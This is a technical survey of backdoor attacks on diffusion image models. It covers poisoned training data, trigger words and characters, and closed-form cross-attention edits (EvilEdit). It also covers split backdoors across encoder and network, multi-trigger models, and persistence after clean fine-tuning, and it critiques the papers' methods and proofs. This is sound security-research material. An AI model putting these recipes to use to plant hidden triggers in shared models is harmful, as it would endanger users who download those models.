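The FID hardly changed for any target. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the network learns pixels faster than meanings, which fits the patch backdoors' shorter training and higher success rates. The size of the gap in success rates is uncertain because each kind of target had its own classifier. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, since the object and style backdoors had stopped improving by 8,000 steps.

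The regularisation term also helped the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues compared it with plain poisoning, in which they trained on patched images with the ordinary loss at different poison rates. After 4,000 steps, the regularised models had better FIDs and reproduced the patch more accurately.

To see what the trigger does inside the network, they drew *attention maps*, which show how much weight each part of the image gives to a token of the prompt. They used a prompt describing a dog running across a field. In the patch model, the trigger's attention was concentrated where the patch appeared. In the object model, it fell on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style model, it spread over the whole image. These maps come from one prompt, but another result also suggests that the object backdoor works on meanings and not on single words.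 A triggered prompt with "puppy" produced a kitten, although "puppy" was not in the training captions for this backdoor.

Ordinary words were harder to use as triggers. When the trigger was "I love diffusion", parts of the phrase were enough to make the patch appear. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by changing the clean prompts in L_reg. Half the time they added some of the phrase's words to the start of a prompt, and half the time they inserted the whole phrase somewhere other than the start. After that, only the full phrase at the start of a prompt set off the backdoor. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) still criticise existing methods for relying on unnatural prompts.

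Fine-tuning the downloaded model on clean data may not remove the backdoor. The landscape patch survived 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning, with an MSE of 0.068 against the original patch. The backdoor disappeared quickly when Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on normal images with the trigger at the start of some captions, but it weakened only gradually when they put the trigger at random positions. A defender would therefore need to know both the trigger and its position.

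### Training a small part of the network

BadT2I trains all 859 million parameters of the denoising network. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, trained only 18 million, in the half of the U-Net that builds its features back up to full size. The last block in this half mattered most. They measured the cost of one pass through 20,000 samples on an A40 graphics card:

| Attack | Parameters trained | GPU memory | Time |
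|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 859 million | 18.5 GB | 7.5 hours |
| Rickrolling | 123 million | 7.0 GB | 3.2 hours |
| BadBlocks | 18 million | 5.6 GB | 1.4 hours |

The savings advertised for BadBlocks, 70% of the memory and 80% of the time, are relative to BadT2I. Compared with Rickrolling, it saves 20% of the memory and 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues also list VillanDiffusion as training the entire system, including the text encoder. But VillanDiffusion's caption attack kept the encoder frozen and trained only adapters, so there was already evidence in 2023 that a backdoor needs few parameters.

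On Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and Realistic Vision v4.0, BadBlocks had success rates of 99.95%, 99.82% and 99.97%. The FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on the first model and fell on the other two. The outputs matched the target less closely than the success rates suggest, with structural similarity of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.81. BadDiffusion's best models came close to 1, but on much smaller images. Wu and colleagues judged success by similarity measures, so their threshold must have been fairly lenient. They also found that below a poison rate of 10%, the few trained layers had difficulty producing detailed targets.

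In BadBlocks, training only one type of layer, whether normalisation, attention or convolutional (ResNet), did not implant the backdoor. Training the normalisation and attention layers together did, but it made ordinary images worse. Training the ResNet layers as well preserved their quality. Including more blocks didn't reliably help and sometimes weakened the backdoor. Wu and colleagues also designed the attack to escape existing detectors.

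*STEDiff* (ICLR 2026) starts from the same problem as BadBlocks, the time and memory that fine-tuning takes. It makes the broader claim that backdoor attacks on diffusion models contain both spatial and temporal redundancy.

### A few photographs of the wrong object

Personalisation methods teach a text-to-image model a new concept, such as a user's own dog, from a few photographs. The user pairs the photographs with a phrase like "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up word, and can then use that phrase to request pictures of the dog in new scenes. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turned this into an attack by pairing the phrase with the wrong photographs. If the attacker trains "[V] car" on pictures of a particular dog, a request for a "[V] car" produces that dog. The attack can make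 the model show a specific object or, in principle, a specific person, whereas BadT2I's cat could be any cat.

The outcome depends on how the personalisation method handles the trigger phrase. *Textual Inversion* adds a new token to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it while the denoising network stays frozen, so the backdoor is strictly in the dictionary, not the network. Even a phrase made of ordinary words can be the trigger. Huang and colleagues made "beautiful car" a single new token that produced a dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their normal meanings when used separately. Without the trigger, the model doesn't use the new vector, so it generates exactly what it would have generated before.

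*DreamBooth* splits "[V]" into existing tokens rather than adding a new one. It keeps their vectors fixed and trains the denoising network to associate them with the photographs. The vectors for "[V] car" are close to those for "car", so the network has to produce a dog for one and a car for the other from similar inputs. VillanDiffusion's weaker caption triggers had the same problem. Huang and colleagues found that DreamBooth's backdoors worked only some of the time.

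The experiments used four to six photographs, with 2,000 training steps for Textual Inversion and 300 for DreamBooth. Each backdoor was tested on 100 generated images, which CLIP classified as looking more like the trigger's object or the target. Across five targets and the trigger phrases "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", Textual Inversion succeeded at least 99% of the time, while DreamBooth's success rate ranged from 44% to 100%.

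Huang and colleagues also varied how many of six training images showed the target dog. The rest showed the ordinary object and were made with the clean model.

| Dog photographs among the six | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 2% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 77% |
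| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 1% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper claims that even one photograph can be enough, but this experiment doesn't test that. In every column except the last, the other images contradicted the backdoor, so the low rates in the left columns don't show what a single photograph would do by itself.

DreamBooth also seriously damaged the models' ability to generate ordinary objects. Huang and colleagues prompted ten backdoored models for plain photographs of seven objects, including backpacks, clocks and cars. On average, between 6% and 43% of the images showed the right object, depending on the object, compared with 94% to 100% for the clean model. The models with Textual Inversion backdoors scored 99% or 100%. The test prompts were close in form to the triggered ones ("a photo of a…"), so DreamBooth may do less damage on other prompts.

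Textual Inversion has its own weakness, which is that the victim has to load the attacker's dictionary. Huang and colleagues think a defender would struggle to find one new token among tens of thousands. This seems too pessimistic for Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's original dictionary is public and comparing it with the attacker's would reveal any additions.

### EvilEdit: solving for the weights

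EvilEdit, by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, uses no training at all. It changes the cross-attention matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. If W is one of these matrices, c_tr the vectors of the trigger and c_ta those of the target, the attacker looks for a new matrix W* that minimises

‖W* c_tr − W c_ta‖² + λ ‖W* − W‖²

The first term makes the new matrix treat the trigger as the old one treated the target. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. This is a regularised least-squares problem. Both terms are quadratic in W*, so there is a single minimum, and setting the derivative to zero gives it directly:

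W* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The attacker computes this for every key and value matrix in the network. This takes about a second because it involves no images, noise or repeated steps. The matrix to invert is only as wide as the text encoder's vectors, which have 768 entries in Stable Diffusion v1.5. Hadas Orgad and colleagues had already used this kind of solution in TIME, a method for correcting a model's assumptions about a concept. Chen, Jiang and colleagues later based SemBD, the backdoor triggered by a scene, on the same idea of editing cross-attention.

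When a single vector represents the trigger, the solution simplifies to

W* = W + W(c_ta − c_tr) c_trᵀ / (λ + ‖c_tr‖²)

The new matrix moves the trigger's output a fraction ‖c_tr‖²/(λ + ‖c_tr‖²) of the way to the target. For another vector u, it adds the full shift from the trigger's original output to the target, multiplied by (c_tr · u)/(λ + ‖c_tr‖²). The edit therefore hardly affects prompts whose vectors have little in common with the trigger's, but it does change closely related ones.

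This matters when the trigger is a phrase. With "beautiful cat" as the trigger and a gun as the target, "cat" or "beautiful" could set off the backdoor by itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore add a term ‖W* c_i − W c_i‖² for each word of the phrase, which keeps that word's keys and values unchanged. The problem is still quadratic and has a direct solution. Each word alone then produced normal images again. The weight λ, normally 1, also has to be large enough, since a value of 0.001 ruined the model's ordinary images.

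The target can also be a photograph. The attacker first uses Textual Inversion to find the vectors that best reproduce the photograph, which takes about five minutes, and then solves the same equation.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also ran three earlier attacks in the same test, which gives a fairer comparison than results taken from separate papers. The trigger was "beautiful cat", the target was a zebra, and an image classifier labelled 1,000 triggered images for each attack.

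| Attack | ASR | FID (clean 16.16) | LPIPS (change to clean images) | Time | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 98.4% | 17.11 | 0.20 | 64 seconds | 635,561 captions |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 0.22 | 12.2 hours | 500 |
| Personalisation | 69.8% | 21.06 | 0.51 | 144 seconds | 6 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 0.16 | 1 second | none |
| EvilEdit, photograph as target | 100% | 16.31 | 0.25 | 302 seconds | one photograph |

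EvilEdit did best on every measure here, and it changed only 19.2 million parameters, or 2.2% of the denoising network. However, the test covered only one trigger and one target, and all the triggered images came from the same short prompt. Huang and colleagues had earlier compared 99.3% for Textual Inversion with 69.4% for BadT2I, but the BadT2I figure matches the average of the two object results in the BadT2I paper (65.8% and 73.0%), which used different objects and a different judge.

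EvilEdit's backdoor also survived some fine-tuning. After 1,500 steps on captioned Pokémon pictures, the success rate was still "up to 90%" according to the paper's introduction and "up to 80%" according to its results section.

Because the edit has a simple form, researchers have since tried to make it more precise. *REDEditing* (2025) transfers a concept along with its related attributes and adds a constraint that protects the model's other knowledge.

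### Poisoned data and ordinary training

All the attackers so far handle the model. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, gave theirs only the training data. Their attack, which the BackdoorDM benchmark calls BiBadDiff, follows BadNets closely:

1. The attacker picks a target class, such as garbage trucks.
2. They take pictures of other things and add a small visual mark to each.
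3. They caption these pictures "A photo of a garbage truck" and put them back in the dataset.
4. The victim trains on the whole dataset with the ordinary loss.

Most of the other attacks require something unusual in the user's prompt. Here, the ordinary prompt for the target class, "A photo of a garbage truck", is enough to make the mark appear in the output. That prompt is the trigger by the definition used for the other attacks, so anyone who requests an image of a garbage truck can activate the backdoor unintentionally.

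Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a poison rate of 10%. They then generated 1,000 images of "garbage trucks" and sorted them with a classifier:

| Output | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong object, with the mark | 54% |
| Garbage truck, with the mark | 19.4% |
| Wrong object, no mark | 0.5% |
| Garbage truck, no mark | 26.1% |

About 73% of the images had the mark, far more than the 10% of the dataset that the attacker had altered. Pan and colleagues call this *trigger amplification*. Comparing with 10% exaggerates the effect, because all the marked pictures share one caption. If the ten classes are about the same size, marked pictures make up roughly half of those captioned as garbage trucks. The model therefore generated wrong objects about as often as they appeared with that caption in its training data. The new effect is the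 garbage trucks with the mark (second row), since the training data contained none. The model had partly learned to associate the mark with the caption instead of the wrong objects.

Most marked images still showed the right object at poison rates below about 5%, and the wrong one at higher rates. This would be expected if correct pictures of the class outnumber the mislabelled ones at low poison rates. At 1%, on the same assumption about class sizes, only about one in eleven pictures with the target caption would be mislabelled. A higher guidance scale, which strengthens the caption's influence, also put the mark in more images.

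Other prompts were barely affected. With 10% poisoning, the FID for the remaining ImageNette classes was 22.88 or 22.94, depending on the mark, compared with 22.91 for a clean model. These figures cover only short prompts for classes in the training set. Lin and colleagues found much worse damage with fuller captions, which are a harder test.

Attacks that rewrite the loss can keep a word's normal meaning while adding a secret one. BadT2I, for example, explicitly trains the model to keep producing dogs when "dog" appears without the trigger. BiBadDiff has no such protection for the target class, and every user can see the damage to it. The advantage of BiBadDiff is that the attacker needs no access to the training run. Nightshade, which also works through training data alone, also targets the ordinary meaning of a concept.

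The attacker can get the mark into the outputs without mislabeling anything. Pan and colleagues also tried a *clean-label* attack, in which the captions stay correct and only the images change. The model no longer produced the wrong objects, so the false captions were responsible for those in these experiments. The mark still appeared more often in the model's images than in the training data.

Amplification can also help a defender. With 1% of the original dataset poisoned, a classifier trained on that dataset assigned 87.1% of marked test pictures to the attacker's class. A classifier trained on images from the poisoned diffusion model assigned only 0.65% to that class, because at 1% poisoning most of its marked training images showed the right object. Its normal accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 99.4% for the first classifier. But at 5% poisoning, a classifier trained on generated images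 still misassigned 55.6% of marked pictures.

### Access, cost and damage compared

The table lists what each attack requires and how it affects clean images. Each FID pair compares a backdoored model with the clean model from the same test, so it shows the damage done by that attack but can't be used to rank the attacks. Only DreamBooth and EvilEdit can be compared with each other, because their figures come from the same test.

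| Attack | What the attacker controls | Data and training | Target | Clean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, captions | training data and training run | 50,000 steps | one picture | FID slightly better on portraits, not on Pokémon |
| BadT2I | training data, loss and training run | 2,000 to 8,000 steps | patch, object or style | FID 12.97 → 12.75 to 13.44 |
| BadBlocks | training data and training run | 5 passes through the data, 18 million parameters | one picture | FID 17.98 → 18.78 on Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
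| DreamBooth | a short training run | 4 to 6 photographs, 300 steps | one particular object | FID 16.16 → 21.06 |
| Textual Inversion | the encoder's dictionary | 4 to 6 photographs, 2,000 steps | one particular object | unchanged without the trigger |
| EvilEdit | the weights | no data, one second | anything a phrase or photograph can specify | FID 16.16 → 16.29 |
| BiBadDiff | part of the training data | 10% of the dataset, victim does the training | wrong objects and a visible mark | FID 22.91 → 22.88 or 22.94, target class excluded |

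## From one backdoor to several: definitions, reasons and early tests

Most of the attacks described so far put one trigger and one target into a model. Some papers describe "multiple" triggers, targets or backdoors, but they use the word for four different things:

- Several triggers with one shared target. When Struppek and colleagues used their attack as a safeguard, they made a set of words associated with nudity all lead to an empty text.
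- Several triggers, each with its own target. In one text encoder, a Cyrillic o might produce Rick Astley and a Greek o a white teapot.
- One backdoor that needs two conditions at once. An editing model might respond only if the picture contains a white square and the instruction contains an exclamation mark.
- Several objects in one triggered image. A prompt for a dog might produce the dog and also an object that the attacker chose.

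The first three differ in what the model has to learn. With two triggers, A and B, and targets X and Y, the attacker wants these outputs:

| Input | Shared target | Separate targets | Joint condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | normal | normal | normal |
| A only | X | X | normal |
| B only | X | Y | normal |
| A and B | X | usually unspecified | X |

Here, *heterogeneous backdoors* are several backdoors in one model, each with its own trigger and target. Qin and colleagues use "heterogeneous" this way for MixBridge, which puts several image triggers into one image-to-image model. Wang and colleagues, whose Hydra attack implants hundreds of concept backdoors from successive attackers, also use the word for a series of attackers with different methods. The two uses don't always coincide, since two attackers could use different methods and still choose the same target.

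MultiAttack (May 2026) uses a backdoor to produce several objects in one output. Its poisoned training data links a trigger to a combination of the user's objects and the attacker's, so the model still draws what the prompt describes. This changes what a backdoor produces but not how many backdoors there are. BadT2I's patches had already left most of the user's picture in place. Chen, Jiang and colleagues similarly gave SemBD, the backdoor triggered by a scene, a target prompt that names several related things, partly to escape detection.

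### A backdoor split between two components

Users of Stable Diffusion often combine a text encoder from one source with a denoising network from another. In *Combinational Backdoor Attack Against Customized Text-to-Image Models*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) put half of a backdoor into each component. Their attack, CBACT2I, should work only when a user combines the two altered components.

The two halves communicate through the prompt's vectors. Rickrolling's encoder turned a triggered prompt into the vectors of the attacker's prompt. CBACT2I's encoder replaces only the first vector with a fixed artificial one, and the denoising network learns to produce the target when it receives that vector. The attacker trains the encoder Ẽ and the network ε_θ separately:

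L_encoder = α · d( Ẽ(y_tr), e_tr ) + (1 − α) · d( Ẽ(y), E(y) )

L_network = β · ‖ε_θ(z′_t, t, e_tr) − ε‖² + (1 − β) · ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, E(y)) − ε̂(z_t, t, E(y))‖²

E and ε̂ are the clean originals, y is a prompt, y_tr is the same prompt with the trigger, and z′_t is the noised latent of the target picture. The vectors e_tr are the clean prompt's vectors with the first one replaced. The attacker fixes this replacement in advance, so each half can be trained without the other. The second term of each loss preserves normal behaviour, as in Rickrolling and BadT2I.

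Jiang and colleagues tested the combinations on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table shows the results with a Cyrillic letter as the trigger and a cartoon as the target. Structural similarity (SSIM) measures how similar the triggered output is to the cartoon.

| Text encoder | Denoising network | FID without trigger | SSIM with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 17.12 | not reported |
| altered | clean | 17.44 | not reported |
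| clean | altered | 17.51 | 0.11 |
| altered | altered | 17.77 | 0.94 |

The complete backdoor succeeded 94.24% of the time when the target was Van Gogh's style. It also reproduced the cartoon in nine combinations of customised encoders and networks, with similarity scores between 0.93 and 0.96.

The evidence that half a backdoor stays dormant is weaker. The only measured case pairs an altered network with a clean encoder. This is the easy case because a clean encoder never produces the artificial vector. An altered encoder sends that vector to a clean network, which was never trained on anything like it. For this second case, Jiang and colleagues show sample images but give no score for triggered prompts.

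This selectivity also makes the backdoor less likely to activate. If one user in a hundred picked the altered encoder and, independently, one in a hundred picked the altered network, only one in 10,000 would have both. Jiang and colleagues accept this and write that they want control over who is affected rather than a high chance of activation. An attacker could make activation more likely by altering two parts that people tend to use together, such as an encoder for anime prompts and a network for a matching style.

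Leaving some encoders clean also weakened the whole-prompt backdoors that Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested in Stable Diffusion 3. But their attacker would have preferred to alter only one encoder, while CBACT2I's attacker wants the backdoor to fail when one of its parts is missing.

### A trigger in both the picture and the instruction

An image-editing model receives a picture and a written instruction, such as "make it snow". In *TrojanEdit*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a white square of 16 × 16 pixels as the trigger in the picture and an exclamation mark as the trigger in the text. The target was either a fixed picture, such as a cartoon cat, or a black-and-white style. They fine-tuned four editing models for 3,000 steps at a poison rate of 4%.

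Training on examples with both triggers didn't produce a joint condition. On InstructPix2Pix, one of the four models, the text trigger alone was enough until Guo and colleagues added a method that rebalances the gradients:

| Trigger present | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, rebalanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0% | 0% |
| Text only | 96.45% | 0% |
| Both | 96.35% | 98.83% |

The first column makes sense. If every poisoned example contains both triggers, a model can learn the easier one and ignore the other, because no example penalises the shortcut. (The paper's abstract names the visual trigger as the one that usually dominates, but the experiments show the opposite.)

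Guo and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the text trigger's larger gradients and offer a proof that these eventually stop the picture trigger from influencing training. They assume that the text gradients are on average at least γ times as large as the picture gradients, where γ > 1, and derive a bound of 1/γ on the ratio of picture updates to text updates. Their theorem is that this ratio falls to zero, which the bound doesn't establish.

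The explanation of the remedy has a more serious problem. At each step, the method computes one gradient for each trigger and combines them:

ρ = ‖G_text‖ / ‖G_picture‖

G = G_text / ρ + ρ · G_picture

This rescaling gives the text term the picture gradient's original length and the picture term the text gradient's, so the method swaps their strengths instead of equalising them. G_text comes from examples with only the text trigger, and G_picture from examples with only the picture trigger. Both sets use the attacker's target as the correct answer, so following these gradients should teach the model to respond to *either* trigger. To teach it to require both, training would have to include examples with only one trigger and a normal edit as the correct answer.

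The published procedure contains no such examples, yet the rebalanced model ignored each trigger when it appeared alone. This result may well be real, but the stated method doesn't explain it. The experiment may have included a step that the description omits.

Across the four models, TrojanEdit's average success rate was 97.75% with the fixed-picture backdoor and 96% with the style backdoor. Without a trigger, it produced the target 0.25% and 1.25% of the time, respectively. Guo and colleagues measure editing quality by the similarity between edited and original images, which averaged 81.25% for the fixed-picture backdoor. Attacks with only a text trigger scored between 70% and 75%. The similarity scores for the style backdoor are unusable. The four scores, 95, 98, 96 and 95, exactly match the attack success rates, so the numbers were probably copied from one table to the other.

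### Thirty-two backdoors in one text encoder

The earliest evidence that different backdoors can coexist comes from the 2022 Rickrolling paper, in which Struppek and colleagues trained up to 32 backdoors into one CLIP text encoder, each with its own trigger character. They drew the targets from a list of 35 prompts for one version of the attack and 35 attributes for the other, and repeated each setting ten times.

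All the backdoors were trained together. Each added its own 32 triggered captions to every step, so an encoder with 32 backdoors processed 1,024 triggered captions per step. These runs had to be moved to a machine with more graphics memory.

When the researchers changed only the trigger character in the prompt "A man sitting at a table", the model produced 32 different targets. They also generated 100 images per backdoor, used CLIP scores to compare them with the target prompts, and concluded that all 32 backdoors together still reliably produced the intended content.

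Some of the other measures got worse as the number of prompt backdoors grew. One of these was the *z-score*, which measures how closely a trigger draws different prompts together:

z = ( average similarity of triggered prompts − average similarity of clean prompts ) / variance of the similarity of clean prompts

A backdoor that turns every prompt into the same target makes the triggered prompts' vectors nearly identical, which gives a high z-score. As Struppek and colleagues added backdoors, the z-score fell and the encoder's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell slightly, but to their surprise the FID improved. Attribute backdoors did not substantially change any of these measures. The paper presents the results as curves without exact values. It also reports a decline in similarity, which according to the text was between the encoder and the original on clean prompts, but according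 to a caption was between triggered prompts and their targets.

The experiments with a single backdoor offer a possible explanation. There, Struppek and colleagues varied β, the weight of the backdoor loss:

| Weight β | z-score | Similarity to target | Clean similarity | ImageNet accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69.24% | 17.54 |
| 1 | 99.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 69.03% | 16.85 |
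| 5 | 83.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 65.77% | 16.39 |

A higher β lowered the z-score, the clean similarity and the ImageNet accuracy but improved the FID. According to the text, adding backdoors had the same effects. If training sums the losses of all the backdoors, 32 backdoors at β = 0.1 have a combined weight of 3.2, which is within the range of β values in this table. Part of the decline may therefore come from giving triggered captions more weight in training, rather than from interference between backdoors. An experiment that held the combined weight constant would help separate the two causes.

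The better FID doesn't mean the encoder improved either, since at β = 5 ImageNet accuracy fell by more than three points while FID improved. Chen and Zhu later found local damage of a kind that an encoder with 32 attribute backdoors could have around many attributes at once, without much effect on its overall scores.

These conditions favoured coexistence. A single attacker chose distinct tokens for all the triggers, trained every backdoor at once and kept the clean encoder as a reference. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a second attacker trains new backdoors into an encoder that already has some.

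Jiang and colleagues later put up to ten CBACT2I backdoors into one model and reported only slight losses in attack success and normal quality. They tried a fixed picture as the target, then Van Gogh's style, then alternated between the two. This is weaker evidence about heterogeneous backdoors than it first seems, because they specify only one picture and one style, so many of the ten triggers may have shared a target. The artificial vector they describe is also always the same, so it couldn't by itself determine which of several pictures the denoising network produces.

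### Why an attacker or a defender might care

Qin and colleagues argue that an attacker would want several triggers to do more damage and be harder to detect. The claim about damage is plausible, because one backdoor could add an advertisement and another could produce an offensive picture. Struppek and colleagues had already shown that extra backdoors can be added without separate training runs.

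The claim about detection is harder to accept. Each additional trigger is one more that a user might hit by accident or a defender might find. If each of ten backdoors independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the chance of somebody finding at least one would be about 40%. Several backdoors would help the attacker if the defender removed one and then assumed the model was clean, but they don't make the model as a whole harder to detect. Qin and colleagues base their argument on what an attacker might want and do not cite an incident.

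Wang and colleagues note that contributors to Hugging Face and Civitai, another site for sharing image models, fine-tune and merge checkpoints, then upload the results for others to modify. Several attackers could therefore leave backdoors in the same model without knowing about one another. Truong and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that diffusion models often learn from open data that may contain poisoned samples, and that open platforms make manipulated models easier to spread. Either route could add a backdoor to a model that already has one.

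This argument requires several attackers to modify the same line of models, though none of them has to want several backdoors. Suppose one contributor in a hundred is malicious and eight people modify a checkpoint in turn. The chance of at least one attacker is about 7.7%, but the chance of two or more is only about 0.3%. The real rates are unknown, and popular checkpoints have far more than eight descendants. Attackers might also target the same popular models, which would make overlaps more likely.

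The earlier backdoors would also have to survive the later training. BadT2I's landscape patch lasted through 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, so survival is possible, but a later attacker's training could do more damage than ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues argue that accumulated backdoors can make one another less reliable. They justify studying the problem by describing how a model with several backdoors could arise, but they cite no documented example.

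## MixBridge: several image triggers in one image-to-image model

In MixBridge, one attacker puts several backdoors into one model. Qin and colleagues keep BadDiffusion's scenario, in which the attacker trains and publishes the model. The model normally does a legitimate job, such as enlarging small photographs or filling in damaged ones. A patch in one part of the photograph makes the model output a particular person's face instead, and patches in other places make it output pornographic pictures.

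As with BadDiffusion's restoration models, the trigger can arrive in a photograph from an outside source. It is less clear who would be harmed, since anyone who adds the patch on purpose already knows what the model will produce. Qin and colleagues have in mind ethical and legal trouble for whoever hosts the model.

### A path between two images

The generators that BadDiffusion attacks start from Gaussian noise, whereas a *diffusion bridge* starts from an image, such as a blurred photograph, and gradually turns it into another image. Bridges can also run in reverse, and *Bidirectional Diffusion Bridge Models* (2025) trains a single network to translate images in both directions.

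Qin and colleagues build on I2SB, the image-to-image Schrödinger bridge that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023. The bridge is named after Erwin Schrödinger, who in 1932 posed the problem of finding the random process closest to a reference process, such as Brownian motion, among all those that begin with one given distribution and end with another.

Each training example for I2SB is a pair. The input is x_1, for instance a low-resolution photograph, and x_0 is the output that the model should produce. Time t runs from 0 at the finished image to 1 at the input. Everything in between is a noisy blend of the two:

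x_t = a_t · x_0 + (1 − a_t) · x_1 + s_t · ε

a_t = σ̄_t² / (σ_t² + σ̄_t²),  s_t² = σ_t² · σ̄_t² / (σ_t² + σ̄_t²)

Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise that the process adds between times 0 and t, and σ̄_t² is the variance it adds between t and 1. If noise enters at a constant rate β, the blend simplifies to

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1 + √(β · t(1 − t)) · ε

Halfway along the path, x_t is an even blend of input and output plus the largest amount of noise. At both ends the noise vanishes. The network trains with the loss

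L = E[ ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t) − (x_t − x_0)/σ_t ‖² ]

Its output therefore gives an estimate of the finished image, x̂_0 = x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t, t). To generate an image, the sampler starts from the input photograph, computes this estimate, takes a small step towards it, adds some fresh noise, and repeats.

### Poisoned pairs and the ordinary loss

The attacker pastes a trigger onto the input photograph, as in BadDiffusion. The formula for x_t already connects any input to any output, so a bridge doesn't need the second noising process or the hidden correction that BadDiffusion required. The stamped photograph serves as x_1 and the attacker's picture as x_0. The attacker only has to add such pairs to the training data and minimise the ordinary loss, as with VillanDiffusion's caption triggers.

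Qin and colleagues support this with a proposition that the bridge generates images consistent with the training pairs. Their proof establishes only that the process has the right distribution of images at each end, which would still be true if somebody shuffled the pairs. A better reason to expect success is that the network receives the whole input without noise at t = 1, so it can learn which output goes with a stamped photograph, and the experiments confirm that it does.

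For the ordinary task, every low-resolution photograph already has a high-resolution original to pair with it. The attacker's pictures have no such relation to the photographs, so Qin and colleagues prepared ten pictures for each backdoor and paired each stamped photograph with whichever of the ten was closest to it in pixel values.

### A theorem about one network with several tasks

With three backdoors, a single network has four tasks to learn. Its training loss is the sum of four ordinary bridge losses, each weighted by that task's share of the data. A clean photograph and a stamped one differ only in a small patch, yet the correct outputs have almost nothing in common. Qin and colleagues argue that the tasks therefore interfere with one another. Their theorem says that a single trained network follows the distribution

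p̃(x_t | x_0) ∝ ∏_i p(x_t | x_0, i)^{w_i},  with w_i = p(i | x_t, x_0, x_1)

The product runs over all the tasks, and w_i is the probability that a sample belongs to task i. This is a weighted *geometric mean* of the tasks' distributions, so it is large only where all the distributions with substantial weight are large. In a summary for general readers, Qin and colleagues say that a single model blends benign and malicious behaviour and does neither well.

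A small example shows what the formula implies. Replace the image with a single number x, and suppose there are two tasks. The first produces values from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second from N(10, 1). With a fixed weight w on the first task, the geometric mean is proportional to

exp( −½ [ w · x² + (1 − w) · (x − 10)² ] ) ∝ exp( −½ [ x − 10(1 − w) ]² )

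which is N(10(1 − w), 1). Equal weights give N(5, 1). Its centre is five standard deviations away from both tasks, so it would almost never produce a value typical of either. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give N(0.1, 1), which is hardly different from the first task alone.

So the theorem predicts serious interference only when several tasks have substantial weight at once. It defines the weights as probabilities that depend on the sample, so they can't take arbitrary values. In the example, if both tasks are equally common, the odds in favour of the first are e^(50 − 10x) to 1. Its weight is 0.99995 at x = 4, 0.993 at x = 4.5 and 0.5 at x = 5. Fewer than four in a million values from the first task exceed 4.5, so it is clear which task nearly every sample came from.

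With weights that vary in this way, the weighted sum of the tasks' scores is exactly the score of the ordinary mixture ½N(0, 1) + ½N(10, 1), which has peaks at 0 and 10, rather than the score of N(5, 1). A geometric mean appears only if the weights are constant. The proof treats them as constant when it moves them inside a gradient with respect to x_t, even though they depend on x_t.

The theorem also assumes that the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to x_t has full column rank, meaning that every small change to the noisy image changes the output. The proof sets the derivative of the loss with respect to x_t to zero and uses the assumption to cancel this matrix. Qin and colleagues call the assumption plausible because the network has far more parameters than the image has dimensions, but the number of parameters doesn't affect the size of the matrix, which has one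 row and one column for each pixel value. If a huge network ignored its input, the matrix would have rank zero. Taking the derivative with respect to x_t is also an odd choice, since training adjusts the network's parameters, not x_t.

### When one network should be able to cope

A standard argument avoids these difficulties and needs only a network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss. Such a network, trained with squared error, outputs the average of the correct answers for a given input. Its guess at the finished image is

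x̂_0 = Σ_i p(i | x_t) · E[ x_0 | x_t, i ]

The network's output is an average of the best predictions for each task, weighted by the probability that x_t came from that task. If x_t makes the task obvious, one weight is close to 1 and the other tasks barely affect the output. If x_t is equally likely to have come from two tasks, the network outputs a blend of two unrelated pictures. VillanDiffusion's weaker caption triggers had a similar problem.

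In a bridge, x_t should rarely be ambiguous. At the start there is no noise, so the patch is clearly visible, whereas BadDiffusion's pattern was covered by full-strength noise. As t falls, the attacker's picture gradually replaces the patch. Confusion is most likely in the middle of the path, where the noise peaks, but even there x_t contains traces of both.

By this reasoning, a large, well-trained network should be able to hold several backdoors with little interference. A smaller or less thoroughly trained one might still struggle, because a small patch has to change its output completely. Qin and colleagues also ask, before stating the theorem, whether a single model is expressive enough to fit all the paths. Limited expressiveness seems a better explanation than the theorem.

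### One expert per task

Their remedy is to give each task its own network. The first stage trains four separate I2SB networks, called *experts*, one on clean pairs and one for each backdoor. Each expert trains on 2,500 batches of 256 pairs. The second stage joins them with a *router*, which assigns every expert a weight based on the input photograph:

w = softmax( Wᵀ F(x_1) + b )

ε_mix(x_t, t) = Σ_i w_i · ε_i(x_t, t)

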